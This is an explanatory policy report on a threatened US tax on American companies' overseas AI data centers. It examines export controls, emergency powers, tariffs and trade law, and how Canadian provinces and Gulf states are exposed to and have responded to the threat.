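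The second part now requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that somebody will pass them on to a forbidden buyer. Unlike the first part, it has an exclusion for American companies. If the company receiving or using the chips, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States, the exporter only has to meet reporting requirements.

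Amazon can therefore get chips for its Malaysian data centers without this license, while the Malaysian company YTL needs one for the same chips. The rule makes it easier for American companies to build in Malaysia than for local ones, though Trump later threatened to tax American companies for building there.

The two policies can be reconciled if the White House distrusts foreign owners more than foreign locations and still prefers data centers to be in the United States. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave no hint in its rule that it considered American data centers abroad a problem. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), even describes the United States as committed to getting other countries to adopt American technology for legitimate business.

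#### When it took effect

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day before Trump's briefing. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report from 16 November, described the rule as taking effect immediately, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) noted the same day that the posted text left the date blank.

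Under its own text, the rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The advance copy scheduled publication for 19 November, and Morrison Foerster confirms that the rule was published that day.

Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license to continue. The public can comment until 19 January.

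The text of the customer rule covers data centers "wherever located" that serve companies from embargoed countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule much more narrowly, as covering data centers in those countries. Johnson also explains that BIS could skip the usual advance notice by issuing an "interim final rule", which takes effect before BIS collects comments.

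#### How the rule could change

BIS could apply this rule to American companies with fairly small edits. The commerce secretary can already add countries to the list of five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS could then delete the exclusion for American companies, and Google would need a license for every shipment to a listed country. It would be convenient to make that change in the final version of the rule, since BIS has to consider the comments anyway.

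Adding Finland would be hard to justify under the rule's current rationale. BIS chose the five countries because of the risk of diversion, and nobody seems to have accused Finland of passing Nvidia chips to China. BIS would need a new reason, such as keeping a minimum share of computing power in the United States.

Lawyers already disagree about how far BIS can go. In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position without abandoning it. BIS calls the change a "logical extension" of the existing requirement that exporters get a license to supply advanced chips to companies based in the same countries. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's assertions about older data centers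 with Chinese customers "contestable".

There is a similar disagreement in Congress. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access because he thought the existing controls didn't cover it, and the House has passed the bill. A company challenging the rule could cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power, although BIS could reply that it is still regulating the chips.

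Foreign governments have been cautious in public. *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Singapore's ministries said they were discussing the rule's scope with Washington and looking for ways to keep trusted access to chips. BIS said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just complained that Commerce was slow to restrict Megaspeed, so the two departments may also disagree on the next step.

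### The AI diffusion rule

The closest precedent for keeping American companies' computing power in the United States is the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security published it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump returned to office.

The rule required a license to export advanced chips to almost every country, with some exceptions. A large American cloud company could apply for a general authorization to build in many countries without a license for each shipment. A company with this authorization had to keep at least 50% of its AI computing power in the United States, with no more than 25% outside the United States and 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group.

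A company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in countries outside the group, such as India, Portugal or Malaysia, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them.

The limits were conditions for the general authorization, so a company that didn't want it could still apply for individual licenses. Chips for the 18 allies, including Finland, Germany and Canada, also had a separate exception for companies based in the group, so Google could probably have equipped its Finnish sites without the general authorization. Trump would need a much stricter rule than Biden's to stop that project.

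Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS argued that the rule would burden American companies with paperwork and damage relations with the many countries it put in a second tier. Both objections would apply at least as well to a tax on building in Finland.

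The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not formally remove the rule until November 2026, and in the meantime companies were unsure which parts still applied. In May 2026 BIS had to issue its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) to confirm that exporters still needed licenses to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China. That requirement dated from 2023, and the guidance addressed confusion left by the 2025 announcement, according to the law firm alert *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A policy that Trump announces at a briefing and never writes down could cause the same confusion.

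BIS never enforced the diffusion rule, so no court decided whether the agency could use export licenses to set a minimum American share. The rule shows that government lawyers thought it could. If Trump wants a limit that could survive in court, his best option is probably a revised rule with a higher American share.

The Trump administration has already used a similar ratio for sales to China. In January it began considering licenses for chips such as Nvidia's H200 under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), with conditions that put American customers first. One condition limits a company's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to 50% of what it ships for use in the United States, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

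BIS could apply the same idea to data centers, allowing a company one chip abroad for every two it installs at home. Alphabet would probably stay within that limit, because it had about three times as much property and equipment at home as abroad at the end of 2024. The Finnish project would not change that ratio much, since Alphabet is spending far more in the United States.

### Emergency powers and the tariff ruling

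The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, lets the president block, regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. He first has to declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad.

In 2025 Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on most of the world. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act doesn't allow this. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the power to "regulate" imports did not include the power to tax them. One of the majority's reasons is especially relevant to data centers. IEEPA uses "regulate" for both imports and exports, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so reading the word to include taxes would make part of the act unconstitutional.

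The ruling almost certainly prevents the president from using IEEPA to tax foreign data centers as well. Presidents have often imposed tariffs under other laws, so if the act doesn't authorize even a tariff, it is hard to see how it could authorize a tax on a data center in Finland. Calling the charge a license fee wouldn't help much if its purpose was to raise money or make the project more expensive.

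But the Court left alone the power to prohibit transactions. Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected in his dissent that, under the majority's reading, a president could block all imports from a country but couldn't charge a $1 tariff on them. Likewise, Trump might be able to forbid Google to build a data center in Finland, but he couldn't charge it for building one.

A ban would reach further than export licenses because it could cover Google's contracts with Finnish landowners, builders and power companies. It could also take effect the day the president signed it. IEEPA allows fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, for attempted as well as completed violations. On Google's $15 billion project, that could in theory mean $30 billion. It would still be a fine for disobeying an order, and a company could avoid it by not building abroad.

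President Lyndon Johnson set a precedent for such a ban on 1 January 1968, when he limited how much American companies could invest abroad, to reduce the flow of dollars out of the country. The limits were tightest in continental Western Europe and lasted until 1974. Johnson used the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress later replaced with IEEPA for peacetime emergencies. The two laws grant powers in similar words, which helps Trump. But Congress wrote IEEPA partly because it thought presidents had stretched the older law too far.

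Courts have usually let presidents use IEEPA against hostile countries. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld President Jimmy Carter's hostage-crisis orders on Iranian assets. Judges have been stricter when a president's order conflicted with one of the act's exceptions. In 2020 they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, partly because IEEPA protects the exchange of information.

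One of the two main objections to a ban on building in Finland is that the act lets a president use these powers only to deal with the emergency he has declared. It isn't obvious how keeping Google out of a NATO country deals with a threat from China. In May 2025 the Court of International Trade rejected some of Trump's IEEPA tariffs for this kind of mismatch, although the Supreme Court later decided the case on other grounds.

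The other objection is the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before a president does something of great economic importance. Three of the six justices in the tariff majority relied on it. In a ban's favor, "prohibit" is much clearer than "regulate", and judges give presidents more room in foreign affairs. A ban would probably have a reasonable chance in court if it covered training sites in countries with close ties to China, and a worse one if it covered every data center in the world.

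Congress could also pass a resolution ending the emergency, but Trump could veto it. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, far more seats than Democrats won in November.

### Tariffs on chips

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security after a Commerce Department investigation, which can take up to 270 days. The semiconductor investigation began in April 2025 and led to tariffs in January 2026, so Trump would not need a new investigation.

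Courts have usually sided with presidents in Section 232 cases. The Supreme Court upheld fees on imported oil in 1976, and lower courts have rejected most challenges to Trump's steel tariffs. They have also let presidents raise tariffs long after the original investigation. The February ruling concerned only IEEPA.

A tariff applies to goods entering the United States, so it would not cover a server shipped from Taiwan to Finland. Trump could put tariffs on Finnish paper or ships, but this would punish Finland without changing what Google pays. The same limit applies to his other tariff powers, including the temporary ones under the Trade Act of 1974 that he turned to after losing the IEEPA case.

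Section 232 could still hurt Google at home. In January 2026 Trump put a 25% tariff on a narrow range of advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200. He exempted chips for American data centers, as well as for repairs, research and several other uses. The exemption already slightly favors building in the United States, because a chip imported for assembly and then sent to a foreign data center would not qualify.

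Trump could take the exemption away from any company that built data centers abroad, so that it no longer covered the chips in the company's American data centers. If he also extended the tariff to all AI chips, Google would owe $2.5 billion on every $10 billion of chips it imported. On $60 billion of imports, it would owe $15 billion, as much as the entire Finnish project costs.

This would be the most practical way to make companies pay without Congress. The administration has already tied chip tariffs to companies' behavior. Under a trade deal in January, Taiwanese chipmakers that build factories in the United States can bring in some of their products without paying these tariffs. Judges might therefore accept tariffs that depend on what a company does. But Google could argue that an Nvidia chip doesn't become more dangerous to import because its buyer also owns a data center in Finland.

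The tariff would also be a strange way to get more data centers built in America, because it would make them more expensive, and the companies with the most foreign sites are among those building the most at home. Smaller American rivals with no foreign sites would benefit.

### The ban on export taxes

The constitutional ban on export taxes binds the president as well as Congress, but it covers only goods exported from an American state. In 1998 the Supreme Court used it to strike down a harbor maintenance charge on exports, because the charge depended on the value of the cargo rather than the services a ship used.

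A tax on servers shipped from Texas to Finland would clearly be at risk, but a tax on servers shipped from Taiwan to Finland might not be, because they aren't exported from an American state. To impose the second tax, Trump would need a law that lets him tax trade between two other countries, and none of the laws discussed here does.

He has already tested this ban. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. Peter Harrell, a lawyer who worked on trade in the Biden White House, argued that the payment conflicted with the Constitution and the export-control act. The White House treated it as a voluntary agreement, although its press secretary said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality. Nvidia later told investors that the government had not published a rule requiring the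 payment.

The companies most affected wanted the licenses, so they had little reason to sue. Others who disliked the deal would have had trouble showing that it harmed them directly.

The administration found a neater method for the H200 that is, on paper, a tax on imports. According to Pillsbury, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before export to China. Chips made in Taiwan therefore enter the country first, where the 25% tariff applies, and then go on to China.

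Trump could try the same thing with chips bound for American companies' foreign data centers. BIS would require a license for the chips and make testing in the United States a condition, and customs officers would collect the tariff when the chips arrived. A 25% tariff on $10 billion of chips would come to $2.5 billion, compared with $1 billion under the 10% excise that Congress might impose. Of the president's options for acting without Congress, this is the closest to the tax that Trump described.

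It also looks a lot like a disguised export tax. The government can at least claim that testing chips bound for China protects national security, but that claim is much less plausible for chips an American company sends to its own building in a friendly country. Google would also have a better reason to sue than Nvidia had, because it can send chips to Finland today without paying anything.

### Outbound-investment rules

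The United States already restricts some American investments abroad. President Joe Biden ordered these restrictions under IEEPA in 2023, and the Treasury's rules took effect on 2 January 2025. The rules ban some investments in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing or AI, and require Americans to report others.

In December 2025 Congress wrote a similar system into law and gave the Treasury until about March 2027 to issue new rules. Besides China, the law covers Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro.

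These rules don't apply to a data center that Google builds for itself in Finland. A company outside China may count as Chinese if Chinese owners control it, so the rules might cover an American company that invested in a Chinese-controlled data center operator in Malaysia. The Treasury can't extend the rules to allies, because Congress has listed the countries they target.

Trump could issue a separate order under IEEPA for the rest of the world, but it would face the same objections as a ban on building. His officials would need companies to report their plans, because the government can't ban foreign data centers it doesn't know about. The existing rules would mainly be useful as a model for that reporting.

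### Pressure without a law

Trump may not need legal authority if companies think defying him would be expensive. His administration has bargained this way several times. In August 2025 it turned grants Congress had approved for the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company. The same month, Apple promised another $100 billion of American investment while Trump was threatening tariffs on chips. Seven AI companies also signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge without any law requiring it.

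The companies most exposed to the data center tax want a lot from the federal government. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. They also need federal permits for some power lines and pipelines, tariff exemptions for their chips, and export licenses for some regions, such as the Gulf. Trump could slow any of these down without giving their foreign data centers as the reason.

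Some of this would be illegal, though a company would have to prove it. Officials can't normally reject the best bid for a contract because the president dislikes the bidder's plans in Europe, and a losing bidder can protest. A publicly announced policy would have a better chance in court. Federal law lets the president set rules for contractors that make government purchasing more economical and efficient, and in 1979 an appeals court let President Jimmy Carter deny large contracts to companies that ignored his guidelines on wages and prices. But in 1996 the same court stopped President Bill Clinton from refusing contracts to companies that permanently replaced strikers, because his order conflicted with labor law.

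The president would struggle to show that a rule against contractors with new foreign data centers would make government purchasing cheaper. The Pentagon also needs data centers near American troops abroad, so the rule would require exceptions from the start.

Delaying permits would be easier but would defeat Trump's purpose, since a company that can't get a power line in Virginia has more reason to consider building in Finland. Offers would probably work better than threats. Trump could promise faster federal permits or tariff exemptions to companies that agreed to build a certain share of their capacity in the United States. Most of the large ones could sign without canceling any projects, because they are already building mainly there.

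Such a deal would leave little for a court to review, because the companies would have agreed to it and their foreign customers would have no obvious right to sue in the United States. It might also leave little public evidence. If Google decided next year to build three server halls at Muhos instead of nine, it could blame weak demand or the Finnish environmental assessment, and nobody outside the company would know whether Trump had influenced the decision.

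## How have Canada's provinces responded?

Canada's provinces have mostly decided to wait. Alberta and Nova Scotia, each with a multibillion-dollar American project, answered reporters four days after the threat, and neither announced a change of plan. The governments of Ontario and Quebec have made no known statement on the threat. Alberta probably has the most to lose, because it wants C$100 billion (roughly US$70 billion) of AI data centers and the largest developers are American. Quebec has less to lose, since companies are asking it for far more electricity than it expects data centers to use.

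### What the premiers' offices said

Ryan Fournier, press secretary to Alberta Premier Danielle Smith, wrote that the province would wait because "there are no real details yet", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Provinces waiting to see if Trump follows through on data centre tax* (2026). He added that Alberta would work with Ottawa and its US partners to ensure "North America leads on AI, together". This is a polite reply to Trump's argument about China, since it puts Alberta's data centers on the American side of the competition with China.

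Nova Scotia was more openly skeptical. Premier Tim Houston's office said that only Trump knew whether the threat was serious, according to Global News' *Provinces waiting to see if Trump follows through on data centre tax*. The office also brought up the 100% tariffs on foreign films that Trump called for last year, which never materialized. The comparison is fair, because Trump announced the film tariffs with just as little detail. But he has also carried out many of his threats against Canada, including tariffs on its steel, aluminum and cars.

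Jaxson Khan, a former federal policy adviser who now runs Aperture AI, expects the threat to "blow over" once big technology companies lobby the White House. Riehl (2026), in *Trump doesn’t want US data centres built in Canada*, thinks Trump is trying to stop companies from looking for a friendlier place to build now that American voters have turned against data centers.

### Why Canada is exposed

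A Canadian data center can do almost anything an American one can, including serving Americans. The minimum round trip through optical fiber is about 5 milliseconds between Montreal and New York, which are about 530 kilometers apart, and about 9 milliseconds between Edmonton and Seattle. A site in Finland has a natural market in Europe, but a company may build in Alberta simply for cheap gas and a quick permit, and a tax could most easily move that kind of project to the United States.

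Canada can also export energy to the United States without hosting data centers. Quebec sells hydropower to New York and New England, and a new cable to New York City can carry 1,250 megawatts, about six times what Quebec's data centers draw at peak. Alberta sends natural gas to the United States by pipeline. If Trump's tax deterred companies from building in Canada, the country might keep selling energy to American data centers but lose the construction work and local tax revenue.

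Trump's warning about China is weak in Canada's case. Canada was one of the 18 close allies in the Biden administration's chip rule, and Alibaba or Huawei would have trouble replacing Meta there.

### The main projects

The table covers the main American projects in Canada. Microsoft's and Amazon's totals are older announcements that cover many sites and several years.

| Company and place | Announced sum | Power | Stage | Who provides the building |
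|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, north of Edmonton (Alberta) | C$13 billion | 1 gigawatt | Under construction | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Point Tupper (Nova Scotia) | C$10 billion | 95 megawatts at first | Lease signed, due to open in late 2027 | EverWind Fuels |
| Google, Beauharnois (Quebec) | C$735 million | Not stated | Announced in 2021 | Google |
| Microsoft, several provinces | C$19 billion, 2023–2027 | Not stated | Expansion of running regions | Not stated |
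| Amazon, Montreal and Calgary | Up to C$24.8 billion by 2037 | Not stated | Running regions | Not stated |

Meta's Alberta site, announced in July, makes the company more exposed to the tax than its older campuses in Europe and Singapore would suggest. A 10% excise on the C$13 billion investment would be C$1.3 billion. The bill could be several times higher if the tax covered equipment, because C$13 billion would not buy enough AI chips to fill a gigawatt site. But Meta has already started building, so a tax on new projects might not apply to the site.

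Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has signed a 20-year lease for a data center in Nova Scotia. BNN Bloomberg reports that the developer, EverWind, plans to finance, build and own it. A tax on American companies that "build" abroad might therefore miss Anthropic, unless EverWind counts as American because of its investors.

A tax on equipment could still apply to Anthropic if it owns the chips. *Anthropic signs lease for $10-billion Nova Scotia data centre* (Riehl, 2026) describes the 95 megawatts as an initial facility. If the C$10 billion paid for only that facility, it would cost over US$70 billion per gigawatt, more than Jensen Huang's estimate for a data center with all its chips. So the sum probably includes the chips, and perhaps some later expansion or power supply.

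### Alberta

Alberta offers data centers natural gas, plenty of land, a cold climate and an electricity market that lets companies build their own power plants. A York University report counted more than 200 planned data centers in Canada, almost 80% of them in Alberta, according to BNN Bloomberg. Officials run a "concierge service" that helps developers through approvals, and more than 70 companies are using it. Many of these projects will probably never be built, as in Texas and Finland.

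Alberta's grid can't supply all the data centers that developers have proposed. In June 2025 the grid operator limited new connections for large users to 1,200 megawatts through 2028, although developers had asked for more than 16,000. The province has since favored companies that bring their own power. It also planned a 2% levy on computer hardware in grid-connected data centers of at least 75 megawatts, starting at the end of 2026. The levy could fall on some of the same companies as Trump's threatened tax, but companies could subtract it from their provincial income tax, so Alberta designed it to add nothing to what profitable companies pay.

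A large gas plant will power a data center near Edmonton that is probably Meta's, according to the opinion article *Smith's Plan for a Huge AI Data Centre Alarms Experts* (Climenhaga, 2026). A gigawatt is about 8% of Alberta's record electricity demand, so supplying the site from the existing grid would be difficult.

Smith faces opposition at home. In August the New Democratic Party, Alberta's main opposition party, called for a moratorium hours before she took part in an online town hall about data centers, according to *Alberta’s Smith to take part in AI data centre town hall* (Calgary Journal, 2026). Outside Alberta, Yves Perron, a Bloc Québécois member of the federal parliament, accused Ottawa of favoring gas-powered sites in the province, according to *Du gaz albertain pour alimenter des centres de données* (Morin, 2026).

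Smith would be unlikely to push for retaliation if Trump imposed the tax. When the trade war escalated in August, she rejected a tax on oil exports and warned that the United States could cripple Canada's energy supply, according to Global News' *Danielle Smith rejects taxing oil exports, pushes increased diplomacy efforts with U.S*.

### Quebec

Quebec offers cheap, low-carbon hydropower but no longer has much to spare. *Hausse des tarifs d’Hydro-Québec* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that data centers accounted for about 200 megawatts of peak demand in February, and that Hydro-Québec, the provincial utility, thought this could reach about 1,000 megawatts by 2035. By October the government was examining requests for 2,500 megawatts, as much as 2 million homes use, according to *Les centres de données veulent l'équivalent en électricité de 2 millions* (Niquet, 2026). Approving a third of those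 requests would be enough to produce all the forecast growth.

Quebec can refuse any project that needs more than 5 megawatts, and Hydro-Québec has asked the energy regulator to let it charge data centers above that size an average of 13 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour. Large industrial customers now pay an average of 6.82 cents. Hydro-Québec estimates that electricity from new sources costs about 12 cents, so at today's rate other customers could have to pay part of the difference.

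Quebec's increase would cost a 100-megawatt data center running at full power all year about C$54 million annually. A 10% American excise on building and equipping the same site would cost at least US$500 million, an amount Quebec's increase would take well over a decade to reach.

Hydro-Québec's consultant, Alexis Renaud-Bezot, doesn't expect the increase to deter many developers. He told the regulator that developers now care more about getting enough power than about its price, and that 13 cents would still be competitive with rates in Ontario, New Brunswick and Nova Scotia, according to Noovo Info's *La hausse des tarifs d'électricité ne devrait pas dissuader les centres* (2026). If he is right, a modest American tax might not deter them either. He was working for the utility that wants the increase, but his argument fits the Carnegie Endowment's estimates of what delay costs.

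Google questioned his comparison with other markets and asked the regulator to reject the rate, or at least to treat existing data centers differently. The company could face higher charges in both countries for its Beauharnois site.

The regulator has not yet decided whether to approve Hydro-Québec's rate increase for data centres. On 26 October a judge struck down two government decrees supporting the increase, ruling that the government may express concerns to the regulator but may not dictate its decision. Hydro-Québec is still seeking the increase, according to MTL Blog's *Hydro-Québec maintains plan to boost rates for data centres despite court ruling* (2026), and hearings continue in December. The newly elected Parti Québécois government still has to set its own energy policy, which may be one reason it hasn't commented on Trump's threat.

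Some Quebecers would be happy if the American companies stayed away. The environmental group Équiterre wants a moratorium and argues in *Notre électricité doit servir au Québec, pas aux milliardaires* that foreign companies own most of the proposed projects. It also says Quebec has no clear law or rules for data centers, which is an exaggeration, since projects above 5 megawatts need approval. Cities that distribute their own electricity have more reason to welcome data centers. Sherbrooke sold C$12.7 million of electricity last year to the company behind a very large project there, according to *Le Sherbrooke playbook* (Beaulieu-Kratchanov, 2026).

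### Ontario, British Columbia and Nova Scotia

Data centers in Ontario can be near Toronto, Canada's largest city, and use a grid that runs mostly on nuclear and hydropower. After developers proposed data centers totaling about 6,500 megawatts, the province proposed a law in 2025 that would require data centers to get its approval before connecting to the grid.

In August, before Trump's threat, Premier Doug Ford argued against relying on data centers in the United States. He said that if Ontario didn't build its own, Canadians' data could fall "into the hands" of Trump (Fox, 2026, *Doug Ford says Ontario can’t let Donald Trump ‘control our data’*). An American company's data center in Ontario would only partly solve this, because the CLOUD Act would still apply.

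Shortly before the threat, Ontario Premier Doug Ford said he wouldn't force data centers on unwilling municipalities and indicated he would respect a moratorium in Mississauga, a large city next to Toronto (Global News' *Ford says he won’t impose AI data centres on unwilling municipalities*). His government has since introduced a data center strategy and criticized the moratoriums, while Toronto and Hamilton have considered motions to give their councils more power over the projects (Global News' *‘Wrong side of history’*).

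British Columbia also relies mainly on hydropower and rations it more strictly. Under a 2025 plan, companies compete every two years for 300 megawatts for AI and 100 megawatts for other data centers. The total of 400 megawatts is less than half of what Meta wants for one site in Alberta.

In Nova Scotia, opposition has focused on the Anthropic project. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Houston resists calls for legislation as AI data centre backlash grows* (2026), some residents of Cape Breton, the island where EverWind wants to build it, are alarmed, and Houston has resisted calls for legislation on data centers. He appeared at EverWind's announcement in October, so he has a political stake in the project.

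### What the trade agreement says

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (called the USMCA in the United States and CUSMA in Canada) has been in force since July 2020. Article 19.12 forbids each government from requiring companies to put their computing facilities on its territory as a condition for doing business there. The article probably wouldn't protect Canada from Trump's threatened tax, even though it sounds like a ban on what he wants.

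The agreement exempts most taxes from its rules, and a company that paid this tax could still do business in the United States. Canada would have a better case against an outright ban on building in Canada, but the US government could still invoke a broad exception for measures it considers necessary for its essential security. The investment chapter doesn't help much because it protects American investors in Canada from the Canadian government, not from their own.

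Article 19.12 of the USMCA may limit Canada's response more than it limits Trump's plans. If Microsoft stopped building in Canada, Ottawa generally couldn't require it to keep a data center there as a condition of serving Canadian businesses. But the agreement's digital trade chapter doesn't cover government purchasing, so a province can still insist on Canadian servers when it buys cloud services for its own records.

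The agreement is not secure. The three countries were due to review it in July 2026. It expires in 2036 unless all three agree to extend it, and any of them can leave with six months' notice. Canada would take a risk by starting a dispute over a tax that doesn't yet exist.

### Would the threat help Canadian owners?

The federal government wants foreign investment and more Canadian computing power. L'Écho de Laval's *Le nombre de centres de données pourrait exploser au pays* reports that a document written for the federal AI minister to use with international investors described plans for a massive increase in data center capacity. Many American companies have signed Ottawa's framework for responsible data center development, which Riehl takes as a sign that they intend to build.

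Under a December 2024 strategy, Ottawa also planned to spend up to C$2 billion on computing power for Canadian companies and researchers. Half of that was for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million was to help companies build data centers, and the remaining C$300 million was to help smaller companies buy computing time. The program would cost less than a sixth as much as Meta's site in Alberta.

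Riehl sees Trump's threat as a danger to Alberta's plan and to the wider effort to expand computing power in Canada. Canadians could also see it as a reason to own more of the country's data centers, since these depend on decisions in Washington. Ford and Équiterre had both made versions of that argument, but without mentioning the tax. There is little sign so far that the threat has changed anybody's policy.

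The first reading is more convincing for the next few years, at least if Trump acts. Bell and Telus, two Canadian telecom companies, are building AI data centers, but unlike Meta, neither needs a gigawatt. Canadian developers could instead build for American tenants, as EverWind is doing. That would preserve much of the construction work and keep the buildings locally owned, though the developers would still depend on American customers.

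Even Ottawa's support for domestic AI has relied on an American company. Ottawa promised Cohere, a Toronto AI developer, up to C$240 million to buy computing power from a new Canadian data center, and CoreWeave, a New Jersey company, was chosen to run it. Data centers owned entirely by Canadians would avoid a tax on American builders but would still need Nvidia's chips, which Washington could withhold through export licensing.

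## What would the threat mean for the Gulf states?

Trump's tax would probably miss most of the new AI data center buildings in the Gulf, because state-backed local companies own them. But if it covered AI chips, it could cost American companies billions of dollars, since those companies are supposed to own most of the chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Trump himself promoted these projects in 2025, in return for promises of large investments in the United States. He has not publicly offered the Gulf states an exemption, and their governments do not appear to have commented on the threat. So far, the war with Iran has damaged the Gulf states' AI plans more than the threat has.

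### The bargain with the UAE

Since 2023 American companies have needed licenses to send advanced AI chips to the Gulf, because Washington feared the chips would end up in China. On a tour of the region in May 2025, Trump offered the UAE far more chips than before. In return, the UAE would invest in the United States, let American companies run most of the computing and keep the technology away from China.

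The UAE has made an unusually specific promise to invest in American data centers. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the UAE deals, it will "invest in, build, or finance" ones "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". A gigawatt in Abu Dhabi therefore requires Emirati money for at least a gigawatt in the United States. The promise is part of a broader pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

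Officials have also described the match in dollars. Under the agreement, the UAE invests a dollar in the United States for every dollar of chips it receives, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a syndicated Bloomberg report. Jensen Huang estimates that a gigawatt data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia equipment. For a data center of that size, the UAE would have to invest about $35 billion to match the chips, but at least $50 billion to match the whole data center. Neither government seems to have published the agreement, so it is hard to say which version binds the UAE.

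The UAE promised to prevent anyone from diverting American technology and to bring its national security rules closer to Washington's. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the two governments agreed to check who uses the new computing power and reserved it for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

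In return, Washington planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42, NDTV reports. Before Trump's trip, it had planned to approve about 100,000. Some of his officials thought the United States got too little for the increase and wanted more detailed security conditions.

The Commerce Department was slow to issue export licenses. By October 2025 it had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies operating in the UAE, including Oracle, but none for G42. That November it allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, apparently each, if they met security and reporting conditions (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*).

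Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, confirmed in May 2026 that the first advanced Nvidia chips had arrived, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Neither he nor Nvidia seems to have said how many. In July the Commerce Department moved the UAE into country group A:5, its list of close partners for export licensing. Countries in that group have generally been exempt from the 2023 license requirements for chips, so many shipments may no longer need a license, although the department could have kept special conditions.

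G42 is also testing software to reassure Washington about how it uses the chips. The software uses cryptography to track each job on a computing cluster and lets American partners see in real time who is using the cluster. This could catch a forbidden customer whom a one-time check at delivery would miss. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, has welcomed the software, but it is voluntary and still a pilot.

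### The terms for Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia made a smaller and much vaguer promise. In May 2025 it pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States, and in November it raised this to almost $1 trillion, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the November agreements. The two governments also signed a memorandum on AI that gives the kingdom access to American systems while protecting those systems "from foreign influence". The published terms do not require Saudi Arabia to match its data centers with ones in the United States.

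The same week, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. It covers chip supplies, investment and building "advanced AI infrastructure", according to the State Department's description in MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025). The plan is to use Saudi land and energy to serve local, regional and global demand, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025). So a year before Trump's threat, his secretary of state endorsed building data centers in Saudi Arabia for customers around the world.

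Qatar has less at stake. The White House counted $1.2 trillion in agreements there in May 2025, but Qatar's AI plans are far smaller. The main one is a $20 billion venture that a subsidiary of its sovereign wealth fund announced in December 2025 with Brookfield, a Canadian investment company. A tax on American builders would not apply to either partner.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

Trump attended the unveiling of the UAE's 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The Commerce Department called it the largest outside the United States and noted that nearly half the world's people live within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE. The original plan was for a single site of 10 square miles (26 square kilometers) with nuclear, solar and gas power.

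G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company. G42's subsidiary Khazna constructs the buildings. The first phase is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate. Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners.

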